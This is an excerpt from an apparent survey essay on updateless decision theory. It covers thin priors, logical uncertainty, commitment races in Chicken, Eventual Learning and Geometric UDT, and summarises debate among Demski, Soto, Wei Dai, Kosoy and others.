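Another reader argued that an agent can't lose by thinking more. If a clever opponent turns itself into a madman who never swerves, the agent can crash into it on purpose, so that the opponent gains nothing by becoming a madman. Wei Dai answered that the agent would then have to disregard a proof that the opponent won't swerve, and that nobody knows how to do that in general. The reader's remedy therefore needs something like the updatelessness that a thin prior was meant to provide.

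Demski concludes that updatelessness still seems right for observations but doesn't seem to make sense for logical uncertainty. He is uncomfortable with this because he doubts that the two kinds of uncertainty separate cleanly. He mentions that agents might *learn* to be updateless, acquiring the right behaviour from experience instead of deriving it from a fixed prior.

### The trade-off between learning and strategy

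In 2024, Soto concluded more generally from his work with Demski on logical inductors that an agent can't have both the full value of information and the full strategic value of ignoring it. Knowing a digit helps an agent in some situations, but letting its choices depend on the digit hurts it in others. Their framework left open exactly which facts an agent should update on.

Soto objects to the idea that the agent should learn everything first and then decide what to use. The rule for deciding may depend on what the agent has learned, in which case the information already affects its behaviour. If the rule doesn't depend on it, the agent chose the rule in advance and so is updateless.

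Soto accepts that the conflict disappears if an agent knows where each fact will matter. If only a quiz host will ever reward the agent for knowing the digit, the agent can commit to calculating the digit for the host and ignoring it everywhere else. The conflict comes from situations and facts that the agent can't list beforehand. So the argument explains why a sufficiently rich thin prior is hard to find, but it doesn't show that an agent with such a prior would face the conflict. Soto also mentions another researcher's unpublished results, in which updateless policies eventually do well as long as few facts are harmful to learn.

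Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *Functional Decision Theory*, objected that an updateless agent still takes in all information and reacts to it as its past self would have wanted. He argued that information therefore can't harm the agent unless someone deliberately punishes it for knowing. Soto agreed that his picture of agents "scared" of information was a caricature. But the agent must still decide in advance how its actions will depend on what it learns, and it may decide badly. Agents with different priors will also decide differently, and then fail to coordinate.

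A second commenter proposed updating on calculations but not on observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it loses only in muggings about mathematics, which should be rare. If one does come up, it could commit itself beforehand, for example by building another agent. Soto gave three answers:

- Philosophers have long disputed whether there is a sharp line between the two kinds of information.
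- Bargaining can create situations equivalent to the mugging, and other agents may not agree to give up the advantage of ignoring what they could prove.
- The agent has to choose its commitment before it has thought much, so the commitment may be a bad one.

The commenter accepted losing some value in exchange for a theory that avoids these complications. That seems reasonable for the mugging, which is contrived. It is less clearly reasonable for bargaining, but neither of them gave a worked example in which an agent gains in bargaining by ignoring mathematics.

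Replying to a shorter statement of Soto's view, another reader said that the order of the steps matters. An agent may already know a fact, as long as it chooses its policy without using that fact. It can then immediately apply the policy to the fact. The agent could use a thin prior to choose the policy, since the known fact would not have affected the prior's probabilities.

Soto thinks real agents are closer to a version of policy selection in which the small, early reasoner also learns, but much more slowly than the large one it directs. The small reasoner may recommend paying Omega for a long time before changing its recommendation. He thinks any problem this approach can't solve is unsolvable in principle.

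### Admitting possibilities that the prior missed

An agent can also regret a commitment because its prior left something out. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, studies agents that become aware of possibilities they had never conceived of. Conditioning can't handle this, since it only redistributes weight among possibilities already in the prior. A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start, given what it can now conceive of, and switches to whichever of the policies still available is best under that prior.

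Their example is also a game of Chicken. Alice's opponent moves first, after predicting her policy perfectly. She believes it will swerve if her policy is always to drive on, so she adopts that policy. When the opponent drives on, she considers for the first time that it might be crazy and never swerve. If p is the prior probability she should have given to this, a policy of driving on regardless is worth −10p and a policy of swerving when the opponent drives on is worth −1, so swerving is better if p is above 0.1. If she treats both kinds of opponent as equally likely, she swerves and loses 1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would crash into a crazy opponent and lose 10.

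But a normal opponent can exploit her open-mindedness. It drives on to make her think of crazy opponents, and she loses 1 when she could have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the best policy under its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer to accept the exploitation.

They leave logical uncertainty open. A thin prior of the form Benson-Tilsen suggested already includes every way of assigning true and false to the sentences of its language, so fewer discoveries would surprise an agent that uses it. Open-mindedness would still be useful when the agent discovers something the language has no sentence for. It doesn't by itself help with lizards, which the prior already contains and may weight too heavily.

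### Learning which prior to use

Demski would also let the agent correct its weights. He argues that people aren't certain which prior they endorse, so an agent built to act on their behalf should learn the right prior instead of keeping its first guess.

He describes a condition called Eventual Learning. Let P_t be the agent's beliefs after everything it has learned by day t. On day t, the agent chooses its policy using the older beliefs P_f(t), where f(t) lags behind t but grows without limit. Suppose f(t) is a tenth of t and the agent calculates Omega's digit on day 100. It keeps paying until day 1,000, when the beliefs it uses first include the digit. If Omega brings a new digit that the agent calculates on day 990, the agent still pays that day, because it uses its beliefs from day 99.

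Such an agent eventually escapes the lizards, but it isn't reflectively stable. On day 50, it would want to commit itself to keep paying after day 1,000. Demski doesn't claim that Eventual Learning is a true norm of rationality. Soto objected that the agent either updates on a given fact or doesn't, so Eventual Learning doesn't avoid the trade-off. Demski replied that, even so, an agent can get some of each benefit over many decisions.

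He also suggests that possible worlds might bargain with each other. Suppose the agent has $500 and Omega will come five times about the same coin. One bargaining rule maximises the product of what the agent ends up with in the two worlds:

| Times the agent pays | Money if Omega asks | Money if Omega rewards | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | $5,450 | 4,200,000 |
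| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | $10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | $15,350 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | $20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | $25,250 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the average pays all five times and is left with nothing if the coin went against it. Under the product rule, it pays twice. Demski admits that the agent gets nothing in return in the world where it pays, so there it would agree to this only as part of a larger bargain.

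*Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski's follow-up, considers a machine that doesn't know whether people value rainbows or puppies. The machine gives each hypothesis probability 1/2 and will find out which world it is in. Filling the rainbow world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling the puppy world with puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies. The last column of the table below is for "nosy neighbours", hypotheses under which what happens in each world matters equally.

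| Policy | Value if each hypothesis cares about its own world | Value if each cares about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbows in both worlds | 50 | 100 |
| Puppies in both worlds | 45 | 90 |
| Whatever people in that world value | 95 | 95 |
| The opposite | 0 | 95 |

An updateless machine with ordinary hypotheses learns what people value and acts on it, but one with nosy neighbours makes rainbows everywhere, whatever it learns. The product rule would reject that policy because making only rainbows is worth nothing under the puppy hypothesis.

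Demski says *Geometric UDT* can be restated in terms of uncertainty about the correct prior, which would extend the worry to logical priors. A commenter asked whether the correct prior would then depend on one's values. Benson-Tilsen's caring measure allows for this, since under it an agent's weights depend partly on what the agent cares about.

In the comments on *Geometric UDT*, Demski agrees that the machine should make only rainbows if the even split represents people's actual preferences. If the split represents uncertainty about their true values, he thinks the machine should pursue whichever value turns out to be true. A reader questions whether that follows when both hypotheses place value on what happens in both worlds.

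### What remains open

Wei Dai, who started the approach in 2009, is no longer sure that it is on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he lists problems that the approach uncovered or failed to solve. He notes that races to commit extend to agents that reason about each other's reasoning, and that it isn't clear how to make the most obvious version of logical updatelessness work or how to define what would have followed if a calculation had come out differently. As far as he knows, nobody has a definitive solution to any problem on the list, and most are "wide open".

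Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a rival mathematical theory of agents, replied that there has been much progress and that it supports the intuition behind updatelessness. She thinks the prior is unavoidably subjective, and that theory could at best single out a class of priors within a constant factor of each other. Wei Dai would find an arbitrary prior unsatisfying, and he thinks it is a task for philosophy to work out what our priors should contain.

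A constant factor can change whether an agent accepts Omega's offer. Two priors that give the digit a 50% and a 0.5% chance of being 1 can belong to the same class, but an agent with the 50% prior pays and one with the 0.5% prior refuses. Even if Kosoy is right, a designer would still have to choose a particular thin prior on other grounds.

Later writing has not settled the dispute. In *Coherent Care*, Demski still defends the appeal of updateless decision theory but denies that it is the perfect theory, and he next wants a theorem about agents that trust their successors. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* cites a 2023 draft report by Soto on why logical updatelessness seems impossible if one takes worlds with different mathematics to be real. This counts more against caring about such worlds as real places than against a thin prior, which only needs to give them weights for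 comparing policies.

### Keeping, weakening or dropping the requirement

A designer who considers reflective stability essential has to keep the requirement in full. Experience then can't correct the weights the agent uses to choose its policy, so the designer must get them right at the start. That includes giving lizard worlds very little weight and anticipating how agents with other priors will behave.

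If "updateless enough" covers only all-upside cases, a thin prior may be unnecessary, because any sensible early beliefs recommend the same policy. If it means a delay, as in Eventual Learning, a thin prior would be very useful, because the agent's beliefs from day 100 would contain exactly the results it had obtained by then, whereas a logical inductor's prices from day 100 also reflect whatever its traders had calculated. The designer would still have to choose the length of the delay, much as policy selection requires choosing when to stop the early market.

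An agent that updates on all its calculations doesn't need a thin prior. It still needs a way to separate what it observes from what it learns about mathematics, so that it can pay Omega in a mugging that depends on a coin flip while using everything it knows about the coin's consequences. A logical inductor's prices mix the two, as the hidden-bit game showed. The agent will still have a reason to commit its later self in advance if it expects a mugging that depends on a digit it hasn't yet calculated.
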